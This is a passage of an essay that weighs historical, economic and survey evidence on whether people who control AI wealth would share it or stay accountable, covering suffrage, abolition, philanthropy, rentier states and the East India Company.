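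### How people won the vote

When powerful people shared power in the past, they may have done so out of generosity or fear. Historians have argued about this most in the case of the right to vote.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and they explain why elites didn't offer money instead. Suppose a revolution this year would gain the poor 100. The rich offer them 20 a year for ten years, but the poor know that the rich can stop paying once the unrest passes. They can count on only the first 20, so they revolt. If they instead get the vote, they still have it after the unrest passes. Using it to win 15 a year for ten years would gain them 150, so they have no reason to revolt.

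Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using data from European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by looking at revolutions in neighboring countries, because a government's plans for reform may themselves cause or calm unrest at home. They found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby. This is strong evidence that outside events pushed elites into reform, but weaker evidence that elites acted out of fear, since news of a revolution also spreads ideas and might have persuaded some elites that reform was right.

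Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed a revolution in France and riots by English farm workers, who smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. But the act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and the farm workers got nothing. It may have worked partly by separating the people who could organize a revolution from those who had most reason to want one.

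Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). When few people can vote, politicians win by handing favors to a few of them, and most of the elite pay for favors that go to others. With a large electorate, favors become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things everyone can use. Nineteenth-century British towns badly needed sewers and clean water, and cholera could spread from the slums to the rich. Most of the elite could therefore gain by sharing the vote, even if nobody threatened them.

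In this account, elites chose reform freely but for their own benefit, so their choice is no more evidence of benevolence than reform under threat of revolution would be. The account also depends on rich and poor people needing the same public services. Owners of AI who had their own power supply, clinics and guards might not care whether public services worked.

More hopefully, Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that people who expect to lose their leverage can use it while they have it to win lasting concessions. But AI policing could take that leverage away before people saw a need to bargain.

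### Britain and the slave trade

The abolition of the slave trade is the strongest case for benevolence, because the Africans whom British ships carried across the Atlantic had almost nothing that Parliament needed or feared. Parliament still banned the British trade in 1807, and the navy then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977). Anthis and Paez cite him for the view that the slave trade was highly profitable just before abolition and that a moral campaign was the main reason it ended.

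*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. That share of income is about seven times what rich countries gave in aid in 2025, though people in Britain then had roughly a tenth of today's income. The estimate includes lost trade and dearer sugar as well as naval patrols, so it depends on how the sugar colonies would have done without abolition, which nobody can know exactly. Half the estimate would still be more than three times the share given in aid in 2025.

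Kaufmann and Pape do not think the British had simply come to care about all of humanity. Many of the campaigners were devout Protestants who wanted to cleanse their own country of sin, and slavery was one sin among several. They also had political influence, because governments often had narrow majorities and needed the votes of members who cared about slavery more than anything else. Ministers gave these members what they wanted in return for support on other matters. In 1806 the campaigners also got Parliament to ban much of the slave trade by presenting the measure as a way to hurt France in wartime.

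Ordinary people added to the pressure. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Few of them could vote, but Parliament already worried about public opinion, especially with a revolution under way in France.

Slaves in the colonies also had some power. They overthrew slavery in what became Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery itself two years later. But even at its most generous, Britain favored people with leverage. The government paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners, who had allies in Parliament. It paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to do several more years of forced labor before they were freed.

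### Beings with no leverage

Enslaved Africans, aid recipients and hens have all received real help from people they could not reward or punish. In each case, someone with leverage used it on their behalf. A few owners of AI might be less constrained than Parliament was, and one who cared about chickens could fund an alternative to factory farming without waiting for voters. But if ordinary people lost their political influence, they could no longer use it to help those who depend on their sympathy.

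The philosopher Hanno Sauer suggests in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) that people should stop trying to widen their sympathy and instead build institutions that make this unnecessary. British aid shows how hard that is when nobody with power insists on it. In 2015 Parliament wrote into law a target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid. The government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021 and later announced a cut to 0.3 percent by 2027, and the people who lost the money could not vote against the cuts.

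The ban on the slave trade lasted much better than foreign aid. One likely reason is that traders moved into other businesses, so after a few decades hardly anyone in Britain stood to gain from bringing the trade back. With aid, a government has to decide every year to spend the money again, and somebody at home would always like to spend it on something else. A yearly payment from the owners of AI would have the same weakness, unless the people who received it could still vote.

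## What very rich and powerful people do with their money

If a few people end up controlling most AI wealth, their habits will matter more than the public's values. Researchers can use lotteries to study how money itself affects such habits, because chance decides which players win.

### Giving after a lottery win

*Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) uses Norwegian records from 1993 to 2021 to examine lottery winners' donations to charity. Small wins made no meaningful difference. For years after winning more than $10,000, people were more likely to donate, and those who did gave a larger share of their yearly income.

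That seems to support the idea that people give a larger share of their income as they get richer, but a habit of giving a fixed share could produce the same result. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and gives away 1 percent. She wins $200,000 and thinks of it as an extra $10,000 a year for twenty years. If she still gives 1 percent of what she sees as her income, her donations rise from $500 to $600 a year, which is 1.2 percent of her salary. Geys and Sørensen themselves attribute the result to winners treating a large prize as a long-term addition to their income.

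*Wealth and charitable giving* (Kotsadam and Somville, 2024) compared how winners and losers of a large housing lottery in Ethiopia responded to a chance to donate. The winners had become much richer, but they were no more likely to give and gave no larger share of their income. But their new wealth was a home, so they may not have had much more cash.

### What winners think of taxes

Rich people can also help others by supporting taxes on people like themselves. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The 3,362 people who replied had won $277 million in total. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so it gave winners no reason to think about their win while answering.

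Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance than similar players who had won less. Each extra $100,000 won shifted opinion against taxing capital by 0.044 standard deviations, a small effect that may have been more than twice as large among recent winners. There was no detectable change in winners' views on redistribution in general, foreign aid, refugees or moral questions.

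As Brännlund and colleagues point out, Doherty, Gerber and Green found much the same in 2006. Large prizes made winners more hostile to estate taxes without changing their overall politics. In 2014, Oswald and Powdthavee found that British winners moved toward right-wing parties. The Swedish results point the same way, but the shift is far smaller and not statistically clear. In *Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (2023), Andersen, Franklin and colleagues found that winners of the Ethiopian housing lottery supported redistribution as much as losers did, but were less willing to tax homeowners.

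Sudden wealth therefore seems to leave people's general sympathies unchanged but make them protective of what they have just acquired. For an AI founder, that would mostly be shares in her company.

People may also forget how lucky they were. The Ethiopian winners thought luck mattered less to economic success than the losers did, even though a lottery had made them rich. *People with higher bonuses don't give more to charity* (2014) describes research by Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos, who found that people who got high bonuses by chance tended to credit their own hard work. They also gave charity about the same share of their money as people who earned less did. Swedish winners showed no such tendency, but founders probably find it easier than lottery winners to believe that they earned everything, because most of them did work hard.

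### Are richer people less kind?

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies suggesting that people of higher social class behave worse. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, the studies found that these people were more likely to break the law while driving, lie in negotiations and cheat to win. The results got a lot of press, but most of the samples were small. Another psychologist, Gregory Francis, calculated that even if the effects were real, there was only about a 2 percent chance that all seven studies would succeed, which suggests that some less successful results went unpublished.

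Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, used surveys with about 1,400 to 37,000 participants. They mostly found that people of higher class were more likely to donate and volunteer, and that they gave a larger share of their income.

That last finding conflicts with a common claim that the poor give proportionally more. In one American survey, donors with average incomes of about $10,500 gave 4.3 percent of their income, while donors averaging about $158,000 gave 2.1 percent. But these figures cover only donors, and poor households are less likely to donate. If 30 percent of the poorer group and 80 percent of the richer group donated, average giving would be about 1.3 percent across the whole poorer group and 1.7 percent across the whole richer group.

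People may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, so Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop tested it on households that didn't know they were being studied (*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, 2021). Wearing postal uniforms, the researchers put letters addressed to someone else into the mailboxes of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, whose average wealth was about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Each see-through envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a transfer card that only the grandson could use.

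Rich households returned 81 percent of the letters and poor households 38 percent. Need explains part of the gap, since poor households were especially likely to keep cash and returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday. But even when the letter contained a card that only the addressee could use, rich households returned 86 percent and poor households 48 percent. In a separate test, the researchers offered €20 to anyone who posted an enclosed letter. Rich households posted 69 percent of these and poor households 60 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

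This supports a modest version of the abundance view, in which people without money worries find it easier to do small favors. The favor took only about three minutes, however. Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give* describes an experiment with similarly low stakes, in which more than 600 Dutch millionaires received €100 each and gave an average of €71.40 of it to people on low incomes. People who give away sums this small may still fight taxes on their companies.

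### Power in the laboratory

The people in those studies had money but no particular power over others. Ana Guinote and colleagues tried to change people's sense of status by telling them, falsely, that their university department had high or low prestige. People who thought they had low status picked up more of the pens an experimenter dropped. Each experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so the result may not be reliable.

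A 2015 experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put people in a position closer to that of someone who controls AI wealth. Some participants became leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could choose options that increased their own pay but left the group with less in total. Those with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to do this. People who had scored as honest in an earlier test behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

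The sums were small, and the leaders held power only briefly, with no reputation or company to protect. The experiment also varied leaders' power, not their wealth. Still, it suggests that an honest person with unchecked power may get worse, which is a reason not to rely on choosing good people to control the wealth.

### Pledged, given and spent

By Forbes's count in 2023, the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lifetimes, less than 6 percent of their combined wealth. Billionaires who have promised to give away more should exceed that share.

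The best-known promise to give away wealth is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers commit at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. *The Giving Pledge at 15* examined their record. It was published by the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich but has published its data.

It estimates that the original signers have given $206 billion. Nonprofit Quarterly contrasts this with the $600 billion first expected from the pledge. About $164 billion went to private foundations and $5 billion to donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants later. Only about $37 billion went directly to working charities. In 2023, the foundations of living original signers still held $120 billion, and the typical one paid out about 9 percent of its assets that year.

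Donors generally can't take money back from a foundation, so putting it there is a real gift. But they or their families usually still decide who gets the money and when, so the recipients have no more say than if the donor had kept it.

Of the 22 American signers who have died, eight met the pledge. Among the living who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold have given away more than half. The rest can still meet the pledge by leaving money in their wills. But 32 of the original American signers are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 166 percent since 2010, after inflation. The institute's figures imply that these 32 have given away about 16 percent of their combined gifts and remaining wealth.

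### Taxes yes, regulation no

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) studied a group more like future AI owners. In February 2017, the researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies, and 691 responded. The paper analyzes only the answers from American citizens or residents, most of whom were millionaires.

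These entrepreneurs were surprisingly willing to pay taxes that benefit other people. Eighty-three percent supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Fewer than a quarter agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy. But 82 percent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence.

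The researchers also asked people to choose among four combinations of policies.

| Group | Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programs | Tax but don't regulate | Regulate but don't tax | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

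The millionaires in the last row numbered only about 70, but no other group in the table came close to the entrepreneurs' 60 percent.

Self-interest explains some of the entrepreneurs' dislike of regulation, but probably not all of it. Of those asked about Uber, 93 percent thought it was fair for the company to raise prices when demand was high. Of those asked instead about florists raising prices on holidays, 96 percent said the same, compared with 39 percent of Democrats in the general public. Among computer science students at Stanford University, 57 percent chose to tax but not regulate, compared with 39 percent of biology students. Many of these views therefore seem to predate the entrepreneurs' wealth.

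The entrepreneurs' support for taxes was benevolent, and it also meant accepting some accountability, because the government can collect a tax even after its supporters stop feeling generous. But they resisted giving regulators or unions a say in how companies operate. If AI companies were taxed but free of such control, the public would share in the profits but would have little say over which jobs the companies automated or which systems they released.

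Their support for taxes may also be weaker than it looks. The specific tax questions were about high yearly incomes, but most of a founder's fortune is in shares. American income tax doesn't apply to the gains on those shares until she sells them. The lottery winners turned against taxes on wealth and inheritance, which would apply to such a fortune. Entrepreneurs also doubted that the government ran programs for the poor well, and preferred that private organizations run them. The survey is nearly ten years old, and several of the most powerful people in technology have since moved toward Donald Trump.

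### What AI founders have promised

Some of the people who may control AI wealth have pledged to give money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. That share was worth about $21 billion in January, when Fortune (2026) reported that each had an estimated $3.7 billion. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company has said it will match them. Amodei has criticized rich people in technology who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* quotes him calling that attitude "cynical and nihilistic". Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, have both signed the Giving Pledge.

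The founders have yet to hand over most of the money they pledged. Anthropic was still a private company in January, so they could not sell their shares on a stock market, and Amodei's essay included no figure for what they had already given. A public pledge like this is ordinarily a statement of intent that no court would enforce. Unless the founders have signed something stricter, they could delay, choose different causes or change their minds, and would risk mainly their reputations. The Giving Pledge doesn't enforce its signers' commitments either.

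Anthropic itself has begun to give. In June, Fortune described Claude Corps, a program that pays people to work with nonprofits. The company promised at least 400 of these nonprofits $10,000 each, at least $4 million in total, along with free use of its AI. The free use may help the nonprofits, but it may also win the company customers.

AI money is also reaching people who don't run the companies. When Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public, about 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune. A few hundred donors would probably support a wider range of causes than one founder, and it would matter less if any one of them changed their mind. But even if they gave away all their shares, the same people would control the company.

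### Does the share rise with wealth?

If the satiation argument is right, people should give away a growing share of their money once they have bought nearly everything they want. The evidence for this is weak. The share seems to rise somewhat between low and high incomes, at least when researchers count people who give nothing. But the lottery studies are consistent with a roughly constant share, and even the 400 richest Americans have given away only a small share.

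Lottery winners also show little sign of running out of things to want. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2020) that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign of the effect fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. The prizes were far too small to show whether satisfaction levels off at a billion dollars.

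A few people do behave as the satiation argument predicts. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. He was the only one of the 22 dead signers to do so, which makes his giving better evidence of his own character than of how having $8 billion affects people.

Even sincere donors can keep getting richer if their fortunes grow faster than they give them away. The original Giving Pledge signers who are still billionaires got about 7 percent richer each year after inflation, despite their gifts. To keep their wealth from growing, they would have had to give away roughly another 7 percent of it every year. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops AI, signed the pledge with his wife, Priscilla Chan, and their fortune has since grown more than fortyfold. If an AI founder gave away 10 percent of her shares in a year when their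 price doubled, she would end the year 80 percent richer.

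## How far AI wealth resembles oil wealth for a government

A government can tax AI companies whether or not their founders choose to give money away. It could then rely on the profits of a few AI companies much as Gulf governments rely on oil. But AI differs from oil in several ways, some of which would leave ordinary people with even less leverage than the citizens of oil states have.

| | Oil | AI | Ordinary people's leverage, compared with an oil state |
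|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's work | Keeps its value | May lose most of it | Weaker |
| How long the income lasts | Until the fields run down | No natural limit | Weaker |
| Police, armies and offices | Need people | May need few people | Weaker |
| Owners | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies | Stronger, if the owners restrain the ruler |
| Customers | Mostly abroad | At home as well as abroad | Slightly stronger |
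| Competition | Exporters can agree to limit supply | Several companies compete | Stronger, since there is less rent to capture |

### What governments live on today

For now, governments in rich countries rely heavily on workers. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) breaks down 2023 tax revenue by kind of tax.

| | Personal income tax and social security contributions | Taxes on goods and services | Corporate income tax |
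|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 49.2% | 31.3% | 11.9% |
| United States | 63.5% | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| Germany | 64.8% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| Norway | 45.2% | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| Colombia | 14.3% | 39.5% | 32.4% |

The first column somewhat overstates the reliance on work, because people also pay income tax on investment income. But the OECD (2025) found that employees' pay was the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries it examined, although its share had fallen in most of them since 2011. Labor income is also the main source of funding for pensions, health care and other social protection in most member countries, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026).

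Taxes on goods and services also depend on work, since most people shop with wages or with pensions that other people's wages pay for. If a government gave everyone the money they spent, a sales tax would mostly bring back the government's own money. If the United States lost all the revenue in the first column, it would have to collect about eight times as much from companies to make up for it.

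Drago and Laine suggested watching for governments that get more of their revenue from companies. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reported that corporate tax rose from 12.3 percent of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions. Most of that rise came before AI companies earned much, so it is not yet a sign of the AI-driven shift that Drago and Laine feared.

Jobs have also held up. A July 2026 OECD report put employment at record highs and found limited evidence that AI was affecting younger workers, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind*.

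The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. His work with Pascual Restrepo treats automation as taking some tasks away from people and creating others. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he said there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed. But adoption can lag years behind what a technology can do, and Acemoglu accepts that the latest models are making real advances in science and mathematics. He also doubts that liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people lost their jobs.

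If AI produces huge profits but leaves most people in work, oil is a good comparison, and Norway is an encouraging example. The comparison is too optimistic if AI takes most of the jobs.

### Income that does not run down

Norwegian electricians were just as useful after the discovery of oil as before it. Transformative AI could make their work worth much less, which would give a selfish ruler less reason to pay for schools.

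Gulf citizens are probably the closest existing case, since foreigners do most of the private-sector work there. Their governments look after them anyway, which is somewhat reassuring. But those citizens staff the ministries, and many could protest in large numbers if the benefits stopped.

Oil fields eventually run down, and Andersen and colleagues found that countries became more democratic after their oil production peaked. AI income has no natural end like this, though it might swing as sharply as the oil price if investors lost confidence.

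In another respect, AI income is more fragile than oil income. A government that seizes an oil field can pump from it for decades, but AI chips become outdated within several years, and a model can fall behind its competitors in months. A ruler who plundered his country's AI companies would soon get less from them, so he would need to keep investors, engineers and chip suppliers willing to work with him. That would give this small group leverage over him, much as merchants had leverage over rulers because they could easily move their silver.

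### Soldiers and cameras

Oil money can pay for an army but can't replace the soldiers, and needing soldiers has historically made governments more generous. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than others did. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think people saw this as fair because the state was already conscripting poor men to fight. According to von Knebel, mass armies also helped ordinary people win the vote.

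*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato and colleagues, traces the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made huge armies practical in the nineteenth century because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

Many rich democracies have gone decades without a mass army. Their citizens kept the vote, but top tax rates fell in most of these countries, partly for reasons unrelated to the end of mass armies. This suggests that when people lose their military value, they lose money sooner than political rights. But those countries still needed workers, and their remaining soldiers could still refuse to fire on a crowd.

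Governments also use force against their own people, and AI already helps them do it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local authorities in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it worked, they used the fact that people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers.

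The study covers AI that helps police rather than replacing them, since human officers still had to make the arrests. Even so, it suggests that AI can make repression cheaper, including for a ruler who has no oil, whereas oil gives a ruler more money to spend on repression.

### Owners who can bargain

Governments own most of the world's oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. In *Combating the Resource Curse*, Weinthal and Jones Luong (2006) argued that private ownership by a country's own citizens can protect against the resource curse better than the usual remedies, many of which need strong institutions to work. Officials who run a state oil company can take its money directly, but if rich citizens own the oil, officials have to tax people who can resist and who want predictable rules. Weinthal and Jones Luong expected this to produce institutions that restrain leaders and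 cope better with booms and busts.

The former Soviet republics offered a good test of the effect of ownership because they inherited the same institutions but chose different owners for their oil and gas. In *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012) conclude that ownership helps explain why the republics' systems of taxing and spending diverged between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. Their conclusion fits the evidence that oil protected autocrats mainly after governments took over its profits in the 1970s.

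But private ownership lasts only as long as the government allows it. Russia sold much of its oil industry to private owners in the 1990s. In 2003 it arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, and the next year a state company acquired Yukos's main production business.

Even if AI owners keep their property, the rules they bargain for may not help anyone else. They would probably want stable tax rates, honest courts and protection from seizure. The government could grant all of these without listening to people who pay no tax.

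An autocrat might also use new owners to free himself from old allies. He depends on party officials, military officers and other insiders, who may stage a coup if he ignores them. The political scientist José Kaire argues that a new source of wealth lets a leader recruit supporters who owe their success to him. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), he gives China as the most likely case. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks nobody knows yet how far this will go.

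It isn't obvious how this would affect everyone else. In Kaire's theory, dictators often crack down on opposition groups to reassure powerful insiders. A leader who no longer needed those insiders would have less reason to repress the opposition, but there would also be one fewer group able to remove him.

### Customers without wages

AI companies sell many of their products in their home country, so they might want people there to have money to spend. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models a country whose business owners control policy and asks which owners would pay to keep their customers.

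In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. AI replaces the skilled workers that mass production used to need, so the middle class disappears and everybody earns the same low wage. Suppose this wage is $100, and each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. People can then buy the ten most basic goods.

If the government takes a third of all profits and shares them out equally, each person gets $20 and can buy twelve goods. The makers of the eleventh and twelfth goods now earn $3.33 per customer after tax instead of nothing. But the makers of the first ten also earn $3.33, when they could have earned $5 on the same sales without the tax. The owners' total profit per customer falls from $50 to $40.

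If one luxury producer set policy, he would choose a payment just large enough for people to afford his product. If the state could not collect enough tax for that, he might prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers kept their jobs. But if owners compete to buy influence, the makers of necessities outbid the makers of luxuries, because they have more to lose from the tax than the luxury makers have to gain, and redistribution falls to zero. Saint-Paul adds that the makers of necessities may try to block AI if they expect public pressure to force high taxes on them once it arrives.

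The result is worse if the $100 wage disappears, because companies would then be paying taxes so that people could buy their products. For every $10 they paid in tax, they would get back $10 in sales but spend $5 supplying the products, for a loss of $5. One company could still gain if the others paid most of the tax, but owners as a group would have no commercial reason to support customers who had no income of their own.

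Competition between AI companies would help customers more reliably than the owners' interest in keeping those customers would, at least while the customers had some money. But the makers of scarce chips might collect some of the rent that AI companies lost to competition.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, is more hopeful about humanity as a whole. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he points out that humans would still receive income after wages disappeared, because they own the capital. Those owners would continue to shape the economy and culture through what they bought. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages, or competition between the systems might push them down.

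Davidson also doubts that a few dozen political and company leaders would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, because a group that small could make a deal and honest AI advisers could warn them. He thinks that if AI reliably does what people want, a few people ending up with nearly all the power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it.

His reply offers little comfort to ordinary people because he expects only a small fraction of them to own enough capital to matter. He accepts that states could lose their reason to put citizens first once citizens' work has no economic value. He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is true for people who still have jobs or votes when they notice the problem, but people who have already lost that leverage will find it hardest to recover.

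### What to expect in different countries

In an established democracy with its own AI companies, the government would probably provide well for people during the first decades, because people could vote for that support and the government would have large profits to tax. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from resources such as oil and minerals weakens a government's ability to raise taxes, but not where institutions constrain its leaders.

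Voters would be more likely to lose influence over other matters, as politicians came to rely on a few companies for revenue and expertise. The risk would be much greater if the government also automated its army and police. This prediction would be wrong if, long after taxes on work had become a minor source of revenue, voters were still voting out governments and getting policies that the AI companies opposed.

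An autocracy with its own AI companies would probably become harder to overthrow. Its ruler could afford benefits like those in the Gulf states but might feel less pressure to provide them. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers expanded welfare when mass movements threatened them, and AI surveillance might stop such movements from forming. Existing benefits might well continue, since they would be cheap and cutting them would make enemies. A country that started with few benefits could end up more like Equatorial Guinea, with little welfare despite its wealth. The ruler's main worry would be the executives, engineers and security chiefs who could turn the AI systems against him. If autocrats greatly expanded welfare when nobody was threatening them, that would be evidence against this prediction.

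Citizens of countries without major AI companies can't vote in the countries where the people who control those companies live. Their governments also have less to bargain with than the governments of oil-producing countries did. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the American and British companies that once controlled Middle Eastern oil. The oil companies needed access to the land, so host governments could demand better terms and eventually take over the fields. AI companies, by contrast, come to sell products, including "sovereign" data centers and models for governments that want to be independent. A government that seized such a data center would have its chips but would still need foreign suppliers for the next ones.

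Such a country could lose wages to foreign AI without being able to tax the profits, and many such countries would start with little revenue. Taxes came to 16.1 percent of GDP in Africa in 2023 and 34.1 percent in OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026). Latin American and Caribbean governments get 49.2 percent of their tax revenue from taxes on goods and services, RegFollower reports. A sales tax can cover a foreign AI company's local sales, but it raises little if local people have no money to spend. Countries with cheap electricity or the minerals needed to make chips would be in a stronger position.

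People in some of these countries might keep more power over their governments than people in richer ones. Where wages are very low, companies have less reason to replace workers with machines, so governments could need their farmers, soldiers and taxpayers for longer. Voters could still remove ministers who served them badly, but the new ministers would have little more to give them. Any share of AI wealth would have to come from abroad, and recent cuts in foreign aid make that seem less likely.

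## What holds an AI company to account

Rentier theory doesn't apply directly to companies, which never taxed people or gave most of those they affect a vote. But companies do need workers, customers and investors. The Intelligence Curse calls AI companies "the new rentiers" because they could sell other businesses AI that replaces workers while employing few people themselves.

Ordinary companies also seem to behave worse when they get money too easily. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good uses for it tend to waste it, since they don't have to persuade anyone to fund their plans. His main example was oil companies, which spent much of their income from the 1970s price rises on poor exploration projects and unrelated businesses. In 1994 Olivier Blanchard and two colleagues studied 11 American companies that received large sums from lawsuits. The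 money didn't improve the companies' business prospects, but managers tended to use it to keep the company independent and themselves in charge.

Those managers became less accountable to their shareholders, who are only one of several groups that can discipline a company.

| Group | What it can do | Probable effect of AI wealth on its hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Quit, refuse tasks, leak information | Weaker as AI does more of the work |
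| Customers | Buy elsewhere | Weaker if they lose their wages or have few suppliers to choose from |
| Investors | Withhold money, replace directors | Weaker once profits can pay for growth |
| Rivals | Take customers and staff | Strong while the race is close |
| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop | Little changed, though rich companies can appeal for years |
| Regulators | Inspect, fine, block products | Weaker if the government relies on the company's taxes or systems |
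| The public | Vote, protest, boycott | Weaker if officials need companies more than voters |

Pressure from customers and rivals doesn't always make a company safer. Competition keeps prices down, but it also puts a company that spends extra months on testing at a disadvantage. A powerful customer can also punish a company for its scruples. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

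### A company that ruled millions

The English East India Company is an extreme example of a company with power over people who had no say in it. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and for about 150 years it was mainly a trading business whose shareholders elected its directors. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces, where more than 20 million people lived. The company had been paying for Indian cloth with silver shipped from Britain, but now it could pay with the taxes it collected from Indians.

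The East India Company's shareholders in London voted themselves bigger dividends, and the British government demanded £400,000 a year. The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Contemporaries thought it killed a third of Bengal's people, though some historians think the toll was lower. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than before the famine because the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard".

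Taxing Bengalis therefore did not make the company answer to them. This fits Bates and Lien's argument, because most Bengali farmers, like Russian peasants, could neither move their land nor refuse to pay.

Parliament gained leverage over the East India Company in 1772, when wars, corrupt employees and unsold tea had left the company unable to pay its debts. The next year, Parliament lent it £1.4 million. In return, Parliament limited dividends, created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. A 1784 law let ministers overrule the directors on how to govern India. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter about every 20 years. Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end the company's trading monopoly, partly because other British merchants wanted a share of the business.

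Some members of Parliament cared about Indians. Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Hastings for misrule, but the trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. The reforms made the company answer to British ministers, not to the people it governed. Despite his warnings about good despots, John Stuart Mill worked for the company for 35 years and defended its rule over India.

In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers mutinied and set off a huge revolt. Britain crushed it and took over the government of India the following year. Soldiers were the one group of Indians the company could not do without, and their revolt ended its rule, although Indians still had no vote under the new government. A company guarded by machines would not face the danger of a mutiny by its soldiers.

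Parliament could impose its terms because the company needed a loan and a renewed charter. AI companies also need a great deal of money, but they don't have to renew a charter to keep operating. A license that expired every few years would give a government the same opportunity to demand changes.

### Staff who can still refuse

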